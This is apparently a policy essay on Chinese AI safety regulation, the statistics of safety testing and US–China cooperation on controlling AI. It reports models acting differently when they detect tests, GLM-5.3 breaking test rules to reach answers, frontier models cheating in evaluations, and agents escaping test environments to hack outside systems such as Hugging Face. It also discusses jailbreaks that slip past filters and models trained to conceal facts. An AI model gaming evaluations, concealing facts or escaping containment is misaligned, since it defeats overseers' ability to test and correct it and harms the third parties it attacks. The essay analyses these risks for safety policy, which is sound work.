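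Real tests of dangerous behaviour are much smaller. A model that refused all 30 of CAISI's malicious hacking requests could still answer 9.5 percent of such requests. Agents make the problem worse because they take many steps. If a tester checks 1,000 separate steps and finds nothing wrong, the corresponding limit for a task of 300 steps is

$$1 - 0.05^{300/1000} \approx 0.59$$

so the tests can't rule out a failure in 59 percent of such tasks. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently. In reality failures probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower the figure for most tasks and raise it for the rest.

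A censor and a safety regulator also worry about different users. The censor mostly cares about what is seen by ordinary people, who usually give up after a refusal, while the regulator has to worry about attackers who keep trying. If a model answers a dangerous request one time in ten, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of an answer. Retrying also helps when the model seldom succeeds at a task. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and at that rate an attacker who runs it ten times has a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

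Developers can answer that they use more than one barrier. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 334 uses and an independent filter misses one such answer in 100, a dangerous answer gets through only once in 33,400 uses. But barriers are seldom independent, because an input that draws a dangerous answer from the model may also cause the filter to miss it. In DeepSeek's own tests of R1, the filter missed about a third of the unsafe answers to direct questions but only 5 percent of those that followed a jailbreak, so a single miss rate would have been badly wrong for one of the two groups.

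Most dangerous answers don't lead to disasters. A phishing email or a weak piece of malware does limited harm, and refusing nine requests out of ten makes such crimes slower and harder to commit. A company can also limit repeated attempts by suspending suspicious accounts. A method that fails as often as Chinese political controls could therefore be worth using against ordinary misuse of a hosted service. It is the wrong method for the few cases where a single failure could kill thousands of people. Those cases call for measures that don't depend on the model refusing, such as keeping the ability out of the model or keeping the model away from the public.

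### Behaviour in tests and in use

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in other use. This is a safe assumption for political speech, since a tester can open an ordinary account and ask the same question a citizen would.

Testers can't do the same with dangerous actions, because they can't let a model attack a real power station to see whether it would. They have to build an imitation, which will differ from the real thing. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. A capable model might notice from these differences that the network isn't real.

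Some models have already changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, a problem TC260 has warned about, and this can severely distort test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real uses but recognises 99 of every 100 tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is 0.05 percent, so it has a 61 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If it did, the tester would conclude that the true rate was below 0.3 percent, when it was actually 5 percent.

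There is more direct evidence from 2026 that models break the rules of a test than that they recognise when they are being tested. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answers. A grader who looked only at the answers would have given it full marks, and training on such grades could teach a model to ignore instructions. UK AISI reported in July that frontier models had cheated in its evaluations.

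In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers disclosed cases in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A chatbot that fails a political test only gives the examiner a bad answer, whereas these agents broke the separation between testing and use that any safety test depends on.

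The problem extends beyond China. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committee has an incentive to stress this danger because it wants American alternatives to Chinese models. But the escaped agents included American ones, and the weakness the report describes lies in the evaluations as much as in the models.

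Developers can partly make up for unreliable tests by examining a model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its answers. The work on Qwen's trained concealment is encouraging, but the researchers knew which subjects to ask about and could look up the truth. A regulator looking for an unknown dangerous aim would have neither advantage.

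## Whether China and the United States want the same kind of control

To stop AI from behaving dangerously, a government has to be both able and willing. American and Chinese officials both say AI should stay under control, but they can mean at least three different things by "control."

Operator control means that an AI system does what the people running it tell it to do. State control means that those people use the system as their government demands. Human control means that someone can still correct or stop the system. A system can be under one kind of control and not another:

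| Case | Operator control | State control | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores every order to stop | no | no | no |
| A company in China lets its chatbot describe the Tiananmen massacre truthfully | yes | no | yes |
| A criminal has a downloaded model write malware | yes | no | yes |
| Police use a model to find people who share banned articles | yes | yes | yes |

The Chinese and US governments share an interest in preventing AI programs that nobody can switch off, because both enforce their laws by punishing people, which doesn't work on such a program. Both also want to keep criminals from hacking with AI, although each may want its own security services to be able to.

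China and the United States disagree about the chatbot, whose answer about Tiananmen is legal in the United States but which the Interim Measures require a Chinese company to prevent. They would probably disagree about the police case too, even though nothing in it is out of control. The China Media Project cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who considers it a catastrophic risk that AI could help authoritarian governments "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion". On that view, a highly controllable model can itself be dangerous.

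State control can also conflict with operator control when a model is exported. Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) describes a Ugandan chatbot, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, that repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China. If its Ugandan developers didn't want that, the model is serving a foreign government's interests over its operator's.

### The clause on dangerous abilities

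Chinese regulators once addressed human control in the same document as their content tests. In a February 2024 technical document, TC260 wrote that providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. Providers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

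The document set this duty but gave companies no method for testing whether their models could copy themselves, because its assessment chapter covered only training data, generated content and refusals.

Less than three months later, the May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the clause. It replaced the chapter that had contained the clause with an overview of problems that AI services "currently face", such as cybersecurity and the protection of personal information. The final standard doesn't restore the clause. It requires companies to look for backdoors, plan for emergencies and protect services used in critical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention AI that deceives people or copies itself. A developer might still have to test for weapons instructions, because they could count as a threat to national security or as content that other laws prohibit.

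Neither text explains the change. The drafters removed the whole chapter, not just the sentence on dangerous abilities, which suggests they were narrowing the standard to things an assessor could check at the time. They may also have thought the dangers were too remote for a chatbot standard.

Officials still addressed the subject after the removal. In September 2024, four months after the draft, TC260 published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It included an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. China's national computer emergency response centre, which had helped draft both the February document and the final standard, coordinated the framework's second version a year later. The subject had moved from a vague duty on companies to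 nonbinding guidance.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese policy has recently begun to address catastrophic risk through non-binding documents, while researchers find that the binding rules emphasise content.

### Framework 2.0 on loss of control

The second version, Framework 2.0, came out on 15 September 2025. It warns that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, in the state-run *China Daily*). The Chinese government would have little reason to publish this warning if it were worried only about what chatbots say.

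The framework also proposes countermeasures. The first principle in its new appendix is that humans should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages (Sheehan and Singer 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). For extreme situations, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control". These help only if someone notices the danger in time and no copy of the system is running elsewhere.

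The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, needs the same care as *anquan*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of the term for AI. In general use, the term can mean that something fails to work according to set rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to direct and manage it. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer despite its training is out of control in the first sense, even though its operator can shut it down at any moment.

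Framework 2.0 uses the term in yet another way when it warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger there is that terrorists could learn from an AI system how to make such weapons, and the framework proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. Because the term can also refer to misuse by people, the passage about AI copying itself and seeking power is much better evidence of concern about human control than the term alone.

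Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for readers in China. The drafters released it during the country's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. Within four months of the first version's release, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

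Both versions of the framework came with official English translations, which is some evidence that they were also meant for foreign readers. Sheehan and Singer's example of a standard already in force concerns the labelling of AI-generated content. It shows that TC260 can turn a framework into rules, but not that it will do so for loss of control.

The experts who explained the framework to Chinese readers treated state control and human control as compatible. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, welcomed its treatment of extreme risks as one of the most important changes. The drafters of TC260's February 2024 document include a Hong Yanqing, very probably the same person, so someone can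 evidently work on content tests and also be concerned about runaway AI.

TC260's 2026 version of this guidance, Framework 3.0, has a separate scheme for managing the risks of agents, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

### The 2026 guidelines on agents

In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines include all three kinds of control, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has a full translation.

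The guidelines divide decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. Users must keep "the ultimate decision-making authority" over what an agent does on its own. This is operator control, and it could determine everyday matters such as whether an agent may send a payment without asking.

But the guidelines put state control ahead of operator control when the two conflict. The user's authority is limited by law, social morality and ethical norms, and agents must also act in line with "mainstream societal values". If a user told an agent to collect signatures for a petition that local officials dislike, the developer would have good reason to make the agent refuse, even though the user has the final say over it.

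The document gives less space to human control. It lists "loss of operational control" as a technical risk, alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks. Officials also want better tools for blocking an agent's forbidden actions and recovering from them. Regulators are to use filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, and to rely more on companies' own assessments for agents used in office work and entertainment. Much of the document concerns how to spread agents through the economy, the courts and public administration.

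Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find American fears about runaway agents overstated. In their view, the scenarios depend on agents having unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. These precautions are sensible, but most depend on software for enforcement, and the agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 got past restrictions their developers expected to hold.

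### American policy in the same terms

The American government also cares what models say about politics. In its *AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, which CAISI did with DeepSeek. The administration told the department to publish the results, but the plan didn't ban models that did badly.

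A presidential order from the same month, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), goes further by requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

| | China's Interim Measures | The American order |
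|---|---|---|
| Scope | services offered to the public in mainland China | language models that federal agencies buy |
| Political demand | uphold core socialist values and prevent forbidden content | be truthful and ideologically neutral |
| Cost of refusing | no legal launch, fines or closure | loss of the contract and possibly the cost of replacing the model |
| Recourse | courts under Communist Party leadership | independent courts and a constitutional right to free speech |

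"Neutral" is a vague standard too, and officials could use it to punish answers they dislike. A company that sells one model to everyone might also adjust it for all users in order to keep its federal customers, so the order could influence what private citizens read. But a company can give up federal contracts and still offer its model to the public, while a Chinese company that fails to satisfy the CAC can't.

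American officials want state control in other areas as well, and a dispute in 2026 tested how far they could go. The Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic after the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It relied on a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation against protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*

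The courts protected Anthropic only partly. The judge suspended a ban on federal use of Anthropic's products, but an appeals court left the company's designation as a supply chain risk in place while the case continued. Some agencies had already stopped using the company's products. Still, Anthropic could challenge the government in public and partly win. Chinese executives have reason to be more careful. When the Chinese AI company Manus agreed to be bought by Meta, the authorities barred its executives from leaving the country during an investigation and eventually blocked the deal.

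The United States has some binding law on human control of AI, but mostly in the states. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law relies on disclosure and doesn't require a regulator's approval before release.

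Proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the news outlet Transformer, compares three bills, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement that resembles Chinese filing in form. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

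China has a national approval system that mainly enforces state control over speech. The United States has no comparable system for speech, and its national approval system for dangerous models exists only in draft.

### Why the Communist Party might fear uncontrollable AI

One reason to take Chinese warnings seriously, according to Sheehan and Singer, is that AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. The Party breaks up independent organisations because they could act without its permission. An AI system that acquires money and computing power and resists shutdown would also be acting without the Party's permission.

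This is a good argument about motive, but it doesn't predict how much the Party will give up for safety. Its leaders also want AI to raise productivity and support an ageing population, and they don't want to fall behind the United States. Sheehan and Singer themselves judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its words and its actions.

A government used to controlling things may also be too confident that it can control AI. If officials believe quotas and shutdown switches will work, they might put AI agents into courts and government offices even if they fear uncontrollable AI in principle. Any later loss of control would then do more damage.

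### Yaqiu Wang's objection

In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026), human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues that ideological control and regime security are core to what Beijing calls AI safety. American negotiators who treat Beijing's priorities as all of China's therefore risk strengthening the system that silences other Chinese voices.

Much of the argument is about why those voices are so quiet. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang warns against taking this result at face value. Chinese censors have removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised surveillance and a planned national online ID system, the authorities deleted her posts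 and suspended her account.

China also lacks the independent organisations that turn private worries into political pressure elsewhere. Users can complain online about scams and lost jobs, but the state decides which complaints to act on, as it did with chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. Nobody can tell how widespread opposition to AI is while the state suppresses it. Wang doesn't show that most Chinese people secretly oppose AI, and many may like it because it is cheap and useful.

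The national standard and the filing process support the claim about regime security. The China Media Project uses similar evidence to dispute the idea that Chinese and Western views of safety are converging. In 2025 it asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models recommended none and instead praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures.

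Even if China's unelected government doesn't speak for Chinese society, it can sincerely fear losing control of AI. Wang names loss of human control among the dangers that make some cooperation with China necessary, and the China Media Project also supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. They mainly object to treating the word "safety" as proof of shared aims.

The lack of independent critics in China also matters for human control of AI. If an American company hid evidence that its model had resisted shutdown, a journalist, an employee or a court might expose it. A Chinese company would face less of this scrutiny, so regulators would have to find the problem themselves.

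### Whether content rules show concern about loss of control

Content rules alone are almost no evidence of whether Beijing fears losing control of AI, because a government would write them whether it feared only forbidden speech or also feared runaway AI. The rules do show that officials want companies to be able to control their models, since a company can't enforce the state's restrictions on a model that ignores its training. But officials may care only about controlling the models' answers.

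Content control can work against human control of AI. People who supervise an AI system need it to report honestly on what it knows and does. The experiments on Qwen showed that training a model to conceal political facts teaches it to mislead its users on some subjects. Such training might also make the model's reports on other subjects harder to trust.

Better evidence comes from measures that a censor wouldn't need. These include Framework 2.0's warning about AI that seeks power, its shutdown mechanisms, and the proposed export controls on AI that writes malicious code. Together they make it likely that some officials and their advisers are seriously concerned about dangerous AI. However, the export proposal mostly addresses misuse, and the parts of the framework about loss of control are not binding. The concern seems real, but Beijing has given it much less legal force than its concern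 about speech.

A binding test of whether an AI system obeys a shutdown order would be stronger evidence of concern about human control, as would delaying a model because it failed such a test. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders might never hear of such a delay.

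## What the case offers to US–China cooperation on AI safety

American and Chinese officials can warn each other when an AI system escapes its operators' control, even if they disagree about political speech. In 2026 the two governments took a small first step towards such warnings.

### The 2026 summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. The table separates their governments' written commitments from what officials said or what only one side reported.

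| Meeting | Written commitments on AI | Remarks and one-sided accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | nothing signed | the leaders discussed guardrails |
| Washington, 23–25 September | an AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is"; Xi wanted it "always under human control" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | none in China's published account | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails"; Xi repeated his call for human control; an American official described an agreement on military decisions |

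The May talks produced little, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The September commitments are firmer because both governments published them. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

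The public remarks that week differed more than the documents did. Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was proposing the incident channel to Chinese officials, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention this expectation or the exchange due that month.

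In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account uses the word *anquan* for "safety", which in Chinese regulation also covers political content. The phrase about human control is harder to read that way. Trump said the leaders had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails".

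The military point comes from a television interview with Bessent the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

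### What researchers have proposed

The search for common ground began well before these summits. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analysed 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read these in the original languages, extracted 430 quotations, and sorted them by risk and governance approach. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries' positions overlapped and settled disagreements by discussion.

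| Overlap | Risks | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | poor transparency to users, unreliable systems | using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, robustness, interpretability | model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks |
| Weak | privacy | risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data and computing, liability, pilot schemes |

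The strongest agreement is on things few governments would oppose. The finding on dangerous capabilities matters more, but it rests partly on provisions that have since been withdrawn. Documents from the American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. On the Chinese side, the study cites a TC260 clause on weapons and malware that the drafters later dropped. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge both changes.

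They also found that the countries can test for the same danger in different ways. A state-linked Chinese institute tests models on hazardous chemicals under the heading "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American evaluations are meant to measure how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could learn elsewhere. Counting forbidden answers doesn't measure this, because some answers about chemicals are useless to a weapon-maker and others save months of work.

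Siddiqui and colleagues recommend government talks on testing for such capabilities and on keeping advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups. They would limit joint technical standards to the safety of commercial products. They also suggest that industry groups work with Chinese companies on labelling AI-generated content, and that experts outside government compare model registration systems.

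RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious about technical help. Its main precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the United States share this technology with the Soviet Union. But American officials withheld it from Pakistan because they feared better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to ready for use. More controllable AI could similarly encourage China to put AI into more weapons. RAND therefore considers incident reporting and risk management safer subjects than technical methods.

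Knight and Singer (2026) go further in their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. They propose that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers while keeping the findings secret. The countries could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to break a model's safeguards. They could also agree on how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people do dangerous biology, using harmless experiments in place of dangerous ones. Each side would withhold its best attacks and any weapons knowledge. Discussions of safeguards would cover external filters and usage restrictions, but nothing that requires access to a model's inner workings.

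That last rule protects American technology but works badly for anyone worried about censorship. Chinese companies use filters and usage restrictions to hide political answers, whereas research on models' inner workings may help people detect concealment.

### Test design and sampling

The sample sizes and pass marks in China's national standard are public, so other countries can learn from its faults. A shared protocol could correct them with ordinary statistical methods, by requiring developers to report every sample of questions they draw, keep the final questions out of training, and meet a minimum score for each risk. The US and Chinese governments could agree on these rules without exchanging any test questions.

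They could also check whether their laboratories measure the same thing. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each draw 400 questions at random from one large bank and put them to the same open-weight model, which fails 10 percent of the time. In 95 percent of such comparisons, their results should differ by no more than about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} \approx 0.042$$

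or 4.2 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that they run the model differently or disagree about what counts as a failure. Definitions are a real problem, as the conflicting refusal rates for DeepSeek showed.

For such a comparison, the laboratories should use questions about harmless tasks. RAND warns that a test of offensive hacking could also help train a model to hack, and detailed questions about pathogens pose the same kind of risk. Each laboratory can keep its dangerous questions secret and still prove that it didn't swap them for easier ones. Before testing, it publishes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the question file. An inspector who later sees the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Someone would have to check separately that the tested model is the one the public gets.

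A censor could use better sampling to measure a model's political obedience more accurately. But the statistical methods are in standard textbooks, so discussing them would give the CAC very little it couldn't already get.

### Regulator access before release

Chinese officials already question chatbots before the public can use them, and American agencies would need similar experience if Congress passed any of its approval bills. The Chinese officials have had to decide when an app needs its own test and how to handle dozens of new models a month. Americans could also learn from one of the system's faults, which is that officials say nothing about the models they hold back.

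Neither government is likely to let the other test its companies' unreleased models, because the testers could learn a model's military uses or collect its answers to train a rival model. The two governments could more realistically tell each other how many models their regulators had tested for dangerous abilities, which kinds of test they had used, and how many releases they had delayed. Once a model was public, the other country could run similar tests to check whether the reported results were believable.

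That check would miss military models and any model that a company keeps for its own staff. The Interim Measures exempt internal use, which is reasonable for a speech regulator because the public never reads the answers. The exemption is much harder to justify for dangerous agents, since the ones that attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026 escaped from test environments. If the two countries checked models only before public release, as Chinese filing does, they would start too late.

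Sharing advice on inspections can also aid political censorship. A procedure that makes companies open their models to safety testers works equally well for officials checking how those models answer questions about Xi. American agencies could limit this risk by discussing how to test whether models can help build weapons or escape human control, but not how to make companies comply.

### Incident reporting

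Diplomacy has made its best start on incident reporting, which may also be where Chinese experience is most useful. All three Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined require some form of it. American officials could ask how quickly companies report incidents, what they leave out, and how regulators separate serious cases from trivial ones.

The two governments should be much more careful about adopting Chinese definitions, because Chinese regulations mainly deal with content. A channel full of reports about forbidden posts would be useless in an emergency. A better definition would cover AI agents that attack foreign computers without orders, and the theft of a dangerous model's weights. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test case. The governments should be able to say whether the US would have had to notify China if the victim had been a Chinese hospital.

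Warnings can also help attackers. If an agent has found an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full report would let the other country's hackers exploit it before anyone had fixed it. The first message could name the affected systems and the protective steps but leave out the attack code. This would make the warning somewhat less useful, but governments would be more willing to send it.

Nobody can prove that a silent government has nothing to report. But an incident that crosses a border leaves evidence with its victims, so the receiving country can compare what it detected with what it heard. If it independently detects a fraction *d* of such incidents, and the other government conceals *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one concealment is

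$$1-(1-d)^k$$

If each incident had a 20 percent chance of being detected, a government that hid ten would have an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once. This assumes that detections are independent and that investigators can trace an attack to its source, which is often hard. It also doesn't apply to an accident that stays inside a laboratory.

According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and only then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with the alerts. That seems sensible, because a warning is useful to the country that receives it even if nobody can verify anything else.

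### Lie detection and honesty research

Chinese censorship has inadvertently helped AI safety research by giving Casademunt and colleagues a real case of concealment on which to test lie detectors. Other researchers can repeat the work without anyone's permission and check the results without a treaty.

Joint research would be harder to arrange. Scoring such a test requires correct answers to questions about Tiananmen or the treatment of the Uyghurs, and a Chinese university that published them would be taking a serious risk. A joint project could instead use models trained to hide something harmless, such as a secret word. But purpose-built models are a less reliable test, so the project would lose much of the Chinese models' value. The practical solution is for researchers in China to study harmless secrets while researchers abroad test the same methods on political ones.

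A censor could also use this work. If a method reveals facts that a model has learned but does not state, a company could run it before release and train the model further to withhold them. RAND's separate concern is that research on models' inner workings has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. Both dangers are real, but much of this research is already public, and a diplomatic ban on discussing it would mostly keep the two countries' safety researchers apart.

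### Safeguards for open weights

Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American policy on open weights that ignored China would achieve little. The political restrictions in these models show how easily a safeguard can be removed, and how much removing it weakens the model's other abilities. Both countries could test safeguards on dangerous abilities in the same way. Before release, a developer would let testers retrain the model with a fixed amount of computing and report how much of its protection remained.

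They could share the test procedure and the rule for when to delay a release, but should keep the most effective retraining recipes private. Whether to share methods for making safeguards last is a harder question, because training that stops a terrorist from restoring a model's knowledge of pathogens might also stop a Chinese student from removing its political restrictions. Methods for keeping dangerous facts out of the training data raise less concern, because details of how to make a weapon appear in relatively few places, whereas facts about modern Chinese history appear in so many that developers have struggled to remove them completely.

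Compliance is easy to check after a release, when anybody can download the model and attack its safeguards, but by then nobody can recall it. An agreement would therefore have to require testing before release, by a laboratory that both governments trust. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain could help sustain the conversation through its AI Security Institute, which has tested both American and Chinese models. But Beijing might not consider Britain neutral, because it is a close American ally.

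Limits on open models also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the attack, but their safeguards blocked the team. It used an open Chinese model instead. At the same meeting, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not deny technology to other countries. Pakistan is a founding member of the 29-country AI organisation that China launched in July, so Beijing would find it awkward to agree to tight limits on open release.

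### Whether measurement can be separated from suppression

Knight and Singer's proposal and the candidate subjects above both rely partly on an obvious but imperfect rule for cooperation, which is to share ways of measuring what models do and keep back ways of stopping them.

A good measurement can become a method of suppression once a developer trains a model against it. Alibaba did this when it trained a small Qwen model on a guard model's scores. If American researchers gave China a much better detector of evasive answers, a company could reward its model for evasive answers that the detector misses.

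It is more useful to ask how specific a method is to dangerous behaviour and how much it adds to what the other side already has.

| Material | Use to a censor | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for sampling and reporting | small, since they are public | very small |
| Test questions on pathogens or hacking | small | large |
| Designs for isolating agents during tests | small | small, if they omit known weaknesses |
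| Tests of whether an agent obeys a shutdown order | small | small |
| General methods for resisting jailbreaks | large | small |
| Filters that an operator can set for any subject | large, though Chinese companies already have them | small |

By this measure, isolation and shutdown are the best technical subjects for cooperation, although China has more experience with others. A shutdown test measures whether people keep control of an agent, whatever political views it expresses, and doesn't help a company decide what a chatbot may say about Taiwan. RAND's objection about nuclear locks still applies, because an army might use AI more widely if it trusted the off switch. That is a reason to exclude tests of weapons systems from the exchange, but a weak reason to leave civilian agents without reliable off switches.

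### Objections and replies

Cooperation could strengthen repression by improving the tools of control. RAND gives the example of post-training on people's ratings, which can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as a belief in freedom. Chinese companies already know this method well, so an American explanation would change little. But sharing new methods for resisting jailbreaks would close one of the ways Chinese users get at forbidden facts. American officials have good reason not to share those methods, even though this means giving up some protection against criminals who use Chinese models.

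Talks could also make censorship look respectable. The CAC could present a meeting with American testers as approval of its whole filing system, and the broad meaning of *anquan* would make this easier. Negotiators can reduce this risk by naming specific behaviour in both languages, such as an AI system copying itself without permission, rather than endorsing "AI safety". They could also work mainly with research institutions. Knight and Singer recommend experts from Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua University for their technical knowledge and closeness to government. But that closeness also means they aren't independent, and Beijing would still control how Chinese media described the talks.

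Critics can also point out that China has built its testing capacity around speech, which would leave American experts with few counterparts. This happened at the first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Knight and Singer think those talks failed because the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who were more interested in foreign policy and chip controls. China has since widened its testing capacity, and Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for weapons risks and deception. Knight and Singer also cite He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. The example is encouraging, but the Party had less to lose from regulating gene editing than it would from slowing its AI industry.

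Verification is a more serious problem, and some subjects are harder to verify than others. Outsiders can test open weights and sometimes detect incidents that cross a border. They can't inspect a secret military system, so the reported agreement on military decisions is almost impossible to check. Even if they could, a human might be "involved" only by approving hundreds of targets with a single click. The agreement could still influence how armies write their own rules, but neither side should reduce its defences because of it.

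Finally, rivalry discourages restraint. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). Washington tightened its chip restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting. RAND argues that even a lead of a few months could matter, especially if AI research speeds up. But most of the subjects considered here don't require either country to slow down. Warning the other side about an escaped agent is somewhat embarrassing, and a common sampling rule requires a little extra testing. Delaying a powerful model could lose a company customers and its government part of its lead, so each side would want proof that the other was delaying too. The incident channel is therefore much more likely to survive the rivalry than any agreement to hold back a model.
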